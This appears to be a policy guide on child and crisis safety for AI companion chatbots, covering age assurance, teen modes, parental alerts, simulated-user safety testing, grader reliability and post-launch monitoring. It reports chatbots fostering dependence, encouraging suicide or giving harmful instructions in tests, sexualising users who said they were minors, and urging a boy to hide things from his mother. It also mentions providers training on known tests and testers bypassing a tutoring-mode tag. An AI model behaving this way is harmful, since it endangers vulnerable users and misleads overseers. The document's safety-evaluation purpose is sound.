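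Tests later that year suggest that the system can miss even obvious signs. Common Sense Media's researchers registered accounts as adults and over a week sent about 1,000 prompts that sounded like a young teenager's, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that none of the accounts moved to the teenage version. When the testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13, ChatGPT remarked on how much people differ "at 13" and kept the accounts in the adult version.

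These were new accounts, and OpenAI's model relies partly on patterns over time, so it might have recognised them after a month. The tests also can't establish an error rate. But a week is long enough for a child to have a harmful conversation, and waiting is hard to defend when the user has stated their age. The example app could turn on the protected mode as soon as someone clearly says they are under 18 and let them contest it afterwards. If the user might be speaking as a character in a story, Sam could ask.

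TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who felt that proving their age would invade their privacy. If ChatGPT wrongly moves a teenager to an adult account, the mistake is harder to correct, because OpenAI allows only the teenager, not their parents, to verify their age, and a teenager who has gained access to the adult version has little reason to submit a selfie for verification.

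### What a protected mode contains

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. It runs on the same app and model as the adult version, but with different settings, prompts, classifiers and screens, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. A provider that rents its model from another company could build something similar, because it controls the parts that differ.

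Under OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI's written rules for its models also exclude first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. A filter that teenagers can't switch off reduces other sensitive content, including dangerous challenges and unhealthy dieting.

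The Youth AI Safety Institute found settings that still let teenagers choose a "friendly" style and increase the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, which can make it seem more like a friend. In a test conversation about friendship, a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, and it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Fowler reports that answers in such conversations were no better after the launch. In the example app, the provider could let the girl change Sam's name and colours but fix the persona's tone for all minors, and test that tone with messages like the tester's.

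Time limits can come from the provider, the parent or the teenager. ChatGPT for Teens suggests breaks, and a linked parent can set Quiet Hours during which the teenager can't use it. Parents can also schedule "Study Hours", when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. The software does this by putting a short tag in front of each message. When the institute's testers deleted the tag, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. The example app should therefore enforce a bedtime on its own servers, where a user can't edit it, while keeping access to crisis help all night.

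Memory is harder to restrict well. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, a linked parent can stop ChatGPT from saving memories and can also turn off voice, image generation and the use of chats for training. Turning off all memory in the example app would protect the girl's privacy but remove the short-lived safety notes. A better default for minors would keep those notes and a few facts the girl has chosen to save. The app would delete everything else after each conversation, including anything the model had inferred about her feelings or family.

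### Parental controls and alerts

To receive alerts, a parent has to create a ChatGPT account and link it to the teenager's. The teenager can unlink the accounts, though the parent receives a notice. Parents can't read the conversations. Consumer Reports notes that a teenager can avoid the controls by opening a second account with another email address or using ChatGPT without logging in.

No parent account received an alert when the institute tested the system. Its testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent account and played four characters who openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI later said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That explains some of the failures, but other accounts had been linked for longer.

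The institute received four alerts during weeks of broader testing. Two came before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, on an account that had sent 990 prompts. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of those prompts warranted crisis resources. One alert arrived three hours after the first such prompt, and the other after three days. Two more came after the launch, on a different account, both within an hour of testing on the topics concerned. ChatGPT didn't repeat either of these alerts as the conversations continued, and neither alert gave the time of the conversation that triggered it.

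The institute infers from this pattern that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious one message is. Four alerts are too few to establish that, and if the system does require several signs over time, that could be a deliberate attempt to reduce false alarms. Even so, parents who expect a warning the first time their child mentions suicide may not get one. The institute found that some mental health apps built for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

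Among the prompts that warranted a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% afterwards, and referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. It encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often after the launch, but that advice can't replace a hotline for a teenager who has no such adult.

The Youth AI Safety Institute gets part of its funding from the industry, including makers of products it tests, and Common Sense Media helped advise OpenAI on the parental controls. Neither connection gives the institute an obvious reason to exaggerate the failures.

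Alerts also reach only families who set them up. If one in ten of the example app's minors had a linked parent account, and those minors were at average risk, a perfect alert system would cover 15 of the 150 who show signs of suicidal planning in a week. The other 135 would depend on Sam's replies and the app's own reviewers.

### Character.AI's end to open-ended chat

Unlike OpenAI, Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce the limit further. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said of the effects of long, open-ended chats, "We don't know whether they're good or bad," according to Deccan Herald.

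Character.AI already had a version for teenagers that used stricter classifiers, offered fewer characters, notified users after an hour and gave parents some information about their child's use. To enforce the new rule, the company introduced its own model for estimating age from a user's interactions and other data. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) reports that adults whom the model misjudged could show ID to an outside company.

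There is little evidence of how well Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for minors has worked. In its guide for parents, eSafety says that minors lost open-ended chat on 25 November 2025, but in its transparency findings the regulator dates the removal for Australian minors, and the introduction of age assurance there, to early 2026. ParentsTogether, an American campaign group, says that Character.AI checked the ages of existing child accounts but not of new accounts registered as adult. If so, a 14-year-old could return within minutes by registering a new account as an adult. The group also found disturbing scenes in the stories that replaced the chats. Neither Character.AI nor a regulator appears to have published figures on how many minors stopped chatting, lied about their age or moved to another app.

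### eSafety's findings on four companion apps

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they had protected children between July and September. It published the results in March 2026. The regulator relied on the companies' answers and didn't test the apps, so the situation could be worse than it reported.

Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi had no robust age checks. They relied on self-declaration, app store ratings or both. Chai took no action against users it found to be under its minimum age, while the other three said they permanently banned or suspended such users.

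eSafety also asked how the services blocked sexual abuse material involving children. Companies can recognise known images by comparing them with a database, but text and newly generated images require a classifier or similar tool. Character.AI said it checked prompts for new abuse material on all its models, and Nomi, Chai and Chub AI each left some models unchecked.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
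|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with no check of prompts for new abuse material | None | 22% | 44% | 33% |
| Checks of replies for new abuse material | All relevant models | All except one hosted by a partner | None | Half of models |
| Referral to help when a prompt mentions self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Staff responsible for trust and safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are shares of models, so a model that handles most of an app's chats counts the same as one that few people use. Nomi's 33% could therefore represent a small gap or a very large one. The quality of the checks varied too. Chub AI relied on a list of banned words and phrases, which a user can avoid by rephrasing a request. When people repeatedly asked for abuse material, Nomi suspended them for only seven days, which eSafety considered inadequate.

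Crisis referral was limited even where it existed. Character.AI looked for a list of terms related to suicide and self-harm, and in its version for minors it also ran a classifier over the chatbot's replies. The girl's remark that nobody would notice if she stopped coming to school probably contains none of those terms. eSafety counts Chai among the apps that didn't refer users to help, which is hard to reconcile with Chai's answer that it passed messages about self-harm to a separate model that provided "resources and de-escalation".

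The staffing figures reflect the size of the companies as well as their priorities. Nomi had seven employees, who it said shared the safety work. A small company can't hire 37 specialists, but it can decide not to launch features it has no staff to supervise. Someone must also be responsible for deciding what happens when a classifier finds abuse material, and neither Chai nor Nomi told eSafety that it reported such material to the authorities.

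After the notices, Character.AI introduced age assurance in Australia and removed chat for minors there. Nomi promised further age checks and said it had added a permanent instruction to reject abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. Chai ended free access in Australia in March 2026. A subscription may deter some children, but it doesn't prove that a user is an adult. Chub AI blocked Australian users altogether. eSafety attributes this to its engagement with the company, but dates the block to 1 October 2025, two weeks before the notices. The notices can't have caused it, although earlier contact with the regulator might have.

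*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), published in August, reports the full survey behind eSafety's figures on children. The researchers surveyed 1,950 children between 2 February and 4 March, just before Australia's new rules on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March. Of the children who had used an AI assistant or companion, 20% reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The most common kind, at 13%, was the chatbot trying to control them in some way. The researchers recruited children through their parents from an online panel, so some children may have hidden their use of companion apps.

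### Exclusion or a safer version

Axios observed that the launch of ChatGPT for Teens was likely to revive the debate about whether teenagers should use chatbots at all. The institute called on OpenAI to keep them off ChatGPT until it could offer a safe version. Excluding minors has a clear advantage over a protected mode because the provider doesn't have to get every reply to a distressed 15-year-old right. Exclusion also suits a product whose long-term effects on young people are unknown, even to the companies that make it.

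But exclusion relies more heavily on age assurance than a protected mode does. A teenager who will lose the app by telling the truth has a stronger reason to lie, and if the lie works, they get the adult version. Suppose exclusion doubled the number of minors in the example app who passed as adults, from 10,000 to 20,000. It would remove 80,000 minors from the app and expose 10,000 more to its adult version. If the 80,000 came to no harm elsewhere, exclusion would do less harm than the protected mode, unless that mode removed at least eight-ninths of the adult version's harm to minors. No provider has shown a reduction close to that. But if the 80,000 moved to another chatbot that was as risky as the protected mode, exclusion would do more harm than the protected mode.

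The decision therefore depends heavily on where excluded teenagers go. They could easily move to another chatbot. Herbert and colleagues found that 78% of Australian children had used a general-purpose assistant, and half of those had used one for personal or social reasons, such as talking about their feelings. Some teenagers would turn to people instead, as some adults did when Zhao and colleagues blocked their AI assistants, but those with nobody to ask have fewer choices.

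Those teenagers would also lose the most. Companion use was more common among children with a diagnosed mental health condition or another disability, and among teenagers who were not heterosexual. Some may use a companion to discuss things they can't yet tell their parents. Supporters of exclusion can reply that these young people may also be the easiest to harm. In the same survey, teenagers who were not heterosexual were more likely to report harmful interactions. These young people's greater need is a reason to offer them help, but it doesn't show that a companion app is the right kind of help.

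Both policies reduce adults' privacy. Predicting age from behaviour means examining everyone's activity to find the minors, and adults misjudged as minors must submit a selfie or an ID. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI conceded this was "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought it worthwhile. Persona deletes the images within seven days and OpenAI never receives them, which answers much of the objection about documents. However, OpenAI may receive a full date of birth when confirmation that the user is over 18 would be enough. The objection to profiling also remains. A provider could make the profiling less intrusive by excluding the content of conversations, though the predictions would probably be less accurate.

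Some adults may be unable to prove their age because they lack a passport or a working camera. A policy of exclusion would shut them out of the app entirely, while a protected mode would remove only some features. OpenAI lets adults misjudged as minors keep using ChatGPT with the teenage protections, which makes a wrong prediction much less serious.

The case for excluding minors is strongest for open-ended companion chat, where attachment is the purpose of the product and teenagers don't need it for schoolwork. For general-purpose assistants, a protected mode is the better choice, since teenagers will use them anyway and have good reasons to. A new companion app should keep minors out of open-ended chat until independent tests show that its protected mode works over weeks of conversation. The example app already has 100,000 minors, some of them attached to Sam, and cutting them off overnight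 could cause the distress that the policy is meant to prevent. Its provider could first close open-ended chat to new users under 18, then give existing minors several weeks' notice, with shorter daily limits until the cutoff and help for anyone who finds it hard to stop.

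## Testing before release

The provider has to run conversations that could go badly to find out whether a protected mode works or whether Sam handles a crisis safely, and it should do this before release. Software can play the user in most of these tests, which is fast and puts nobody in danger. The result then depends on who wrote the simulated user, who grades the replies and how many conversations the provider runs.

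### From a hazard to a test

Each hazard in the risk assessment needs at least one scenario that describes a user, a situation and something the chatbot might do wrong. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides 13 kinds of harmful behaviour into 135 specific failures, such as dismissing a user's feelings as trivial. For the example app's entry on self-harm, one failure could be Sam agreeing that nobody would miss the user. The scenario might be the girl's message about school, sent at eleven at night after a week of bad sleep.

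Clinicians should help write the simulated users, because people in danger often don't say so plainly. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examines VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, using ten user profiles written by clinicians. The profiles differ in age, symptoms, level of risk and willingness to talk about it. Some describe users at no risk, so the test also catches false alarms. Young people should edit the younger profiles, since an older clinician may not know how a 15-year-old hints that something is wrong. They can do this on paper, without acting out a crisis.

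The provider should test the complete product, with the persona, memory, classifiers and helpline card switched on. Testing only the rented model would miss any effect of Sam's persona on the replies. Some conversations should start with an empty memory and others with several weeks of notes, because an old note could reveal the danger or make Sam more likely to agree with a hopeless remark. Every conversation should end with a reply from the chatbot, as in VERA-MH, so that graders can assess how it responds to anything the user discloses in the last message.

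Graders then need a written standard. In VERA-MH, they judge whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of what an AI can do. The chatbot's worst behavior on each point determines its rating, so good replies can't make up for a dangerous one. Rating each point separately also shows what to fix. GPT-4o graded 90 conversations with three general-purpose models and judged that in half of them the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

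The person accountable for safety should write down the pass marks before anyone sees the results, because a team with a launch date will find reasons to accept a disappointing score. For the example app, the marks might be:

- no encouragement of suicide, harmful instructions or sexual role-play with a minor in 3,000 conversations for each of these hazards
- no direct question about suicide in at most 5% of the conversations that call for one
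- no group of users with clearly worse results than under the previous version

The 5% figure is a judgement, and another provider could justify a different one. The provider should repeat the full set of tests when the underlying model changes, and at least a smaller, fixed set after any change to the system prompt, persona, memory or classifier thresholds.

### Crisis conversations on eight chatbots

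*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, published in October 2026, tested companion apps and general-purpose chatbots with the same simulated users. The researchers work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Between May and July 2026, they tested the public versions of Replika, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and three Character.AI characters: a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader".

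A language model simulated six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each person had two versions, one with thoughts of suicide but no plan and one with a plan. The researchers ran ten conversations for every combination, 960 in all, each 20 turns long. GPT-5.4 then labelled the replies, using red flags to mark nine harmful behaviours, such as validating a harmful belief or minimising distress. A reply could receive several red flags. GPT-5.4 also recorded seven protective behaviours, but these did not cancel a red flag.

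| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more red flags | Average red flags per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | 86.7% | 17 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

The general-purpose chatbots varied widely. Grok did about as badly as Replika, and excluding Grok lowers the group's average from 5.0 red flags to below 3. Even Claude, one of the safest chatbots, received at least one red flag in 46.7% of its conversations.

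The companion apps did worst when the user had a suicide plan. Replika's average rose from 6 red flags to 18, and the best friend's from 11 to 21, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. The companion apps glorified suicide, encouraged the user to act or gave harmful instructions in 71% of their conversations with users who had a plan. Character.AI's content filter interrupted one such conversation only at the eighteenth turn, and the chat then continued.

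A chatbot could recognise the danger and still respond unsafely. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and received five or more red flags in nearly the same share. Companion apps often listened without judging, but in conversations with users who had a plan, they made referrals to crisis help only 17.9% of the time, compared with 96.7% for general-purpose chatbots. This comparison is among the most reliable in the evaluation because graders can more easily tell whether a reply offers crisis help than whether it minimises distress.

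A weakness of the grading is that nobody reported checking GPT-5.4's labels against human ones, although six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", which accounts for about 30% of the companion apps' red flags at the planning stage. Leaving it out lowers the average at that stage from about 19 to 13 for companion apps and from 5.5 to 4 for general-purpose chatbots, but the companion apps still have more than three times as many red flags.

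Smaller differences are less reliable. Each chatbot had only 120 conversations, so the gap between Claude's 12 bad ones and GPT-5.5's 20 could easily be chance. The judge also came from the same company as GPT-5.5. And the evaluation can't show whether the companion apps failed because of their models, their instructions or some other part of the product. Their providers would need to know this to fix them.

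### Turning failed tests into a guardrail

CompanionSafe covers more kinds of harm and adds a tool for reducing them. Liao and colleagues tested five closed and five open-source models. They gave each model a short description of a companion to play, so the results concern models in a companion's role, not finished apps. They created 1,300 settings, 100 for each of the 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, and each setting had a user, a matching companion and a situation.

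Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. The researchers told it which failure they were testing for and instructed it to press for that failure. They did not tell the model under test about the failure or the instructions. They ran every setting at four lengths, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled each conversation safe or unsafe.

| Turns | Average share unsafe | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 1.2% | 23.0% |
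| 3 | 19.7% | 3.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 5.1% | 51.3% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 5.4% | 57.9% |

Among the seven-turn conversations that failed, 84% were still safe after the first reply, so a test that checks only the first reply would miss most of these failures. A longer conversation offers more chances to fail, so the table doesn't show that each reply becomes more dangerous as a conversation goes on. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, 51% of seven-turn conversations would fail, far more than the 28% that did.

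GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest failure rate, averaging 3.8% across the four lengths. But it failed 27% of the time on "infidelity", meaning behavior that a user could experience as cheating, such as declaring love for someone else. That category accounts for more than half of its failures. Infidelity counts as much as self-harm in the overall score, although few people would consider the two equally serious. A provider should therefore set a pass mark for each hazard and ignore the overall score.

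The researchers then used the failures to train CompanionGuard, a classifier that checks a companion's latest reply. For each failed conversation, they found the first unsafe reply and made two training examples: the conversation up to that reply, labelled "safe", and the same conversation with the reply included, labelled "unsafe", so that the classifier could learn from the difference. Training an existing open model on 16,846 such examples took about half an hour on eight high-end processors, which even a small company could afford to rent.

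On 857 examples kept back for testing, CompanionGuard was right 73.5% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 5 (72.0%) and far more often than the model it started from (46.7%). It was also much better at naming the kind of harm. Based on the published figures, it caught about 74% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 27% of safe ones. Blocking more than a quarter of Sam's harmless replies would ruin the app. The rate of wrongly flagged replies should be lower in ordinary chat, because many of the safe test examples came from conversations that were about to go wrong. The provider would still have to measure it.

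CompanionGuard did worse on real conversations than on the researchers' own test. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 77 on that test, 59 on AICompanionBench (2,123 Replika conversations from Reddit) and 42 on CompanionHarm (1,391 real companion conversations). The example app could use such a classifier to choose which replies to check more carefully, but shouldn't rely on it as the only safeguard.

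Other benchmarks are narrower. INTIMA, for example, tests a fixed list of companionship behaviours, so it is probably more useful for studying attachment than crises.

### How far graders agree

All of these scores depend on graders being able to tell a good reply from a bad one. The clinicians in OpenAI's 2025 evaluation agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each accepted 70% of replies at random, they would agree on 58% of them. OpenAI doesn't give the figure needed to correct for this, but if chance agreement were 58%, then 74% agreement, the midpoint of the reported range, would be less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

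Bentley and colleagues, who all work for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, report better agreement. Three clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-4o judged the conversations, its agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the judge matched clinicians on only 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the point, and was more lenient.

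*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found poor agreement among three psychiatrists who scored 360 single replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, even after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed on most. These coefficients also fall when most replies are similarly good, so they may overstate the disagreement. But interviews showed that the psychiatrists also wanted different things. One mainly checked whether a reply could hurt someone, another whether it would lead the user to seek help, and the third whether it suited the user's culture and was clear about the limits of AI.

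An evaluator's standards can have a large effect on a score. Two psychiatrists rated the same replies on how clear the chatbot was about its limits. One gave an average of 3.8 and the other 2.1, because the second wanted an explicit reminder that it was an AI and not a professional. With a pass mark of 3, the replies would pass with the first psychiatrist and fail with the second. Averaging the two scores gives just under 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

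The provider can avoid much of this disagreement by deciding the disputed question and putting the answer in the standard. VERA-MH's form has 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked clearly about suicidal thoughts, and this specificity probably explains some of the better agreement. Its clinicians also shared an employer and received feedback during the study. A standard can still be wrong when agreement is high, because agreement shows only that people can apply it consistently.

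Model judges add their own errors. Bentley and colleagues tried four judges, which caught between 77% and 85% of the cases where the clinicians' majority rating was a high potential for harm. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that model judges broadly follow human ratings but give inflated scores. In CompanionSafe, people labelled 17.3% of a sample of 390 conversations unsafe, while three model judges labelled 13.7%, 16.1% and 18.7% unsafe. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded its own conversations, it found about a third as many failures as people did, though there were only a handful of failures.

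Bentley and colleagues recommend against letting a model grade itself and suggest pooling several judges. However, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found that a single judge did slightly better than a jury of models when evaluating replies to users with psychosis.

Rare failures cause the same false-alarm problem for a judge as for the crisis detector. Suppose 3 of the example app's 3,000 test conversations are harmful, and the judge catches 80% of harmful conversations but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 152 conversations, of which two or three would be real failures. The raw failure rate would be 5%, when the true rate is 0.1%. Clinicians should therefore read every flagged conversation, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

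### How many conversations are enough

A chatbot can pass every test conversation and still fail some of the time. If 1% of conversations would fail, the chance that 300 independent conversations all go well is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A provider that sees no failures in 300 such conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of conversations, if that number is fairly large.

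| Clean conversations | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Example app's 1,500 at-risk users affected each week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Up to 389 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 or 2 |

The last column assumes that each of the 1,500 users with signs of suicidal planning has one risky conversation a week, and that the test conversations resemble theirs. The first row shows the limits of small groups of test conversations. The Singapore researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of chatbot, user and stage, enough to expose a common failure but not to rule out a rare one.

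If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the provider needs about 3,750 conversations with no detected failures to support the same 0.1% limit. With a judge that catches every failure, the provider needs about 4,740 conversations to allow one failure and still claim 0.1%. It has to set the number of conversations and allowed failures in advance, because running more conversations until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

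Running many test conversations is easier than making them independent. Three hundred conversations with ten simulated users are 30 variations on each user, and if Sam mishandles one of those users once, it will probably do so again. With even a modest correlation of 0.1 between conversations with the same simulated user, the 300 would provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. The upper limit would rise to about 4%, or 58 of the at-risk users. Writing more profiles is therefore a better use of money than repeating the old ones.

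A strict pass mark also rejects some good products. A version of Sam with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a failure. The risk of rejecting a good product is worth accepting when testing for failures that could contribute to a death, but not for failures such as an awkward reply about a user's birthday.

### Why a good result can mislead

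Simulated users behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who asked an AI system to carry out practical tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the AI succeeded more often with them than with people. These faults would matter at least as much when a simulator plays an unhappy teenager talking to a chatbot.

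The problem also appears in VERA-MH. Clinicians found its simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental health concerns but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote. The users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched their instructions in 36.5% of ratings. When clinicians rated a user's suicide risk differently from the intended level, they nearly always rated it lower. A test might therefore contain fewer guarded or high-risk users than its designers planned, and guarded users like the girl are the hardest to recognise.

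The choice of simulator can matter more than the choice of judge. When Liao and colleagues changed the model that played the user, the share of unsafe conversations in the same sample of settings ranged from 5.1% to 18.7%. A company could therefore make its product look much safer by choosing a gentler simulator. But a simulator instructed to provoke failures may produce more of them than ordinary users would, so the company can't use any of these rates to determine how often its product will fail after launch.

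*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares whole sets of simulated and real conversations about the same tasks, because a simulated set can be too uniform even when each conversation in it looks plausible. The example app could make the same comparison using ordinary chats that adults agree to share from a trial version. It shouldn't recruit suicidal people to make the crisis tests more realistic.

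Most scripts are also short, and seven or even 20 turns can't reproduce months of nightly conversation. The Singapore researchers chose 20 turns partly because most of their pilot conversations had converged by about the fifteenth, but that may reflect the simulator more than how people behave. OpenAI's tests across several conversations come closer. The example app could go further by simulating sixty consecutive evenings, with Sam's real memory carrying over, and grading the first, thirtieth and sixtieth. This would be slow and expensive, but it is the closest a provider can get before launch to the conditions under which dependence develops.

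Providers can train a chatbot to pass a test they have already seen. Open tests such as VERA-MH let outsiders check the method, but they also show providers the questions. CompanionGuard shows that failed tests are useful training material, but once a provider has trained on them, they can't serve as evidence that the product is safe. Providers should have outsiders write a separate set of test scenarios, never show it to the development team, and replace it regularly.

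### Independent ratings on the model of car tests

A company that writes, runs and grades its own tests has an interest in the result. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, proposes an independent body to test AI companions and publish comparative ratings. It would also cover general-purpose chatbots when people use them for emotional support. The body would be modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars and given them star ratings since 1997.

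Euro NCAP's influence comes from the buyers, fleet managers and insurers who read its ratings, as it can't ban a car itself. When the Rover 100 received one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew it. Goutbeek also cites research in which cars with five stars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than cars with two. Euro NCAP estimates that it helped save 78,000 lives in its first twenty years, though its effect is hard to separate from those of new laws and better technology.

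There is a good case for copying this rating scheme. Parents currently have no reliable way to compare chatbots, and the Singapore evaluation found differences large enough for a rating to be useful. With 120 conversations per product, the evaluation clearly distinguished Replika from Claude but not Claude from GPT-5.5, so a rating body should publish broad bands rather than rank every product.

Chatbots would be harder to rate than cars. A car stays the same after it is sold, but a provider can change a chatbot without telling anyone. A rating would therefore need to state the date and the version tested, and it should lapse after a major change. Researchers can also compare crash ratings with injuries on the road, but nobody has yet shown that users of chatbots with better test scores come to less harm. Until someone does, a rating measures only how a product behaves in tests.

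Chatbot users may also respond to safety ratings differently from car buyers. Almost nobody wants an unsafe car, but some teenagers might choose a companion with a low rating because it refuses fewer requests. Ratings would probably influence parents, schools and app stores more than the users most at risk. They would still be useful, particularly if the body publishes separate results for minors and for each hazard, since a polite chatbot could earn a good overall rating despite responding poorly to crises.

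Goutbeek wants EU law to stop providers from obstructing such tests, by contract or by technical means, and to make them show consumers the results, much as appliances carry energy labels. Without such a rule, a company could close the accounts of testers who embarrass it. The testers would need ordinary consumer accounts, as the Singapore researchers had, because the APIs that many companies sell to developers give access to the model but leave out much of what surrounds it in the app.

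The testing body could be part of the European Commission's AI Office, an independent non-profit, or initially a joint project of a few governments. The non-profit seems the best choice, because the AI Office already supervises some of the same companies and is short of money. It should take no fees from the companies it rates and should keep some of its test scenarios secret. A few governments could start without waiting for a new law, as Britain's transport department did when it ran the first of the car tests that became Euro NCAP.

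## Monitoring, complaints, model changes and closure

Tests before release use simulated people, so the provider learns how Sam affects real users only after launch. From then on, it also holds users' conversations and has to decide how closely to monitor them, how to respond when something goes wrong, and what will happen to users and their chats if the model changes or the company fails.

### What to measure

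As with the pass marks for its tests, the provider should fix its measures in advance, along with the level at which each one triggers a review. The example app could start with these weekly figures:

| Measure | Starting level | Level that triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Minors who chat for over three hours without a break | Under 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Crisis conversations in which Sam fails to ask directly or offer help | 5% of confirmed cases | 8% |
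| Goodbyes that Sam answers with a plea, a question or a hint | Almost none of 250,000 | 250 |
| Complaints about sexual content on a minor's account | None | 1 |

These levels are judgements, and the provider should revise them once it has a few months of its own data. Software can count long sessions and bad goodbyes without anyone reading a chat. A person has to judge whether a crisis reply failed, but reviewers already read the roughly 2,050 conversations a week that pass the detector's higher threshold, so they can grade Sam's replies at the same time. About 1,050 of those conversations involve someone with signs of suicidal planning. If Sam's replies failed in 5% of these, reviewers would find about 52 failures a week. A failure rate of 8% would produce 84, which would be well outside the usual weekly variation.

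The people the detector misses are much harder to find. Even at its lower threshold, it misses 150 a week among about 989,000 unflagged users, so staff would have to read the chats of about 6,600 people, on average, to find one. The provider can't justify that much intrusion. It will have to learn about missed cases from complaints, relatives, and users who mention a bad night when they come back.

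The person accountable for safety should run the weekly review, independently of the product team. In 2025, US state attorneys general wrote to thirteen companies, including OpenAI and the makers of Character.AI and Replika. They asked developers to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", according to California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*.

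### Complaints and appeals

If a fault affected 1,000 of the example app's users in a week and one in a hundred of them complained, the provider would get ten complaints, and ten different support agents might each treat theirs as an isolated case. The provider should therefore label every complaint with the hazard type and model version, and have one person read all the complaints that share the same labels.

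A company that ranks complaints by number can put a serious problem near the bottom of its list. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed complaints about Replika and found that 23 of them, or 2.9%, were about role-play. In some of these, users wrote that the chatbot kept sexualising them after they had said they were minors.

Users need to be able to report a reply from inside the chat. Parents, teachers and bereaved relatives need a way to report problems without an account. Whether or not a statute requires a complaints process, the provider should also let users appeal against decisions about them, such as a suspension, a mistaken safety note or a wrong age. The example app's age model mistakes 45,000 adults for minors, most of whom could correct the error with a selfie. If 2% couldn't, staff would need to review 900 cases, which would take 150 hours at ten minutes each. These users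 should be able to keep using the protected mode while they wait.

### Investigating an incident

Suppose a mother complains that the companion chatbot Sam encouraged her 14-year-old son to hide from her that he was skipping lunch. The provider should first stop the automatic deletion of that conversation and record which model, system prompt and memory produced the reply. Then it can rerun the conversation a hundred times. If Sam gives a similar reply in four of them, the fault is real, and a test of ten such conversations would have missed it about two times in three.

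Next, the provider should search recent chats for the same fault, because the boy is unlikely to be the only one affected. It should tell the mother what it found and report serious cases to the regulator. A public summary could state how many people were affected, when the provider learned of the fault and what it changed, without quoting anyone's chat.

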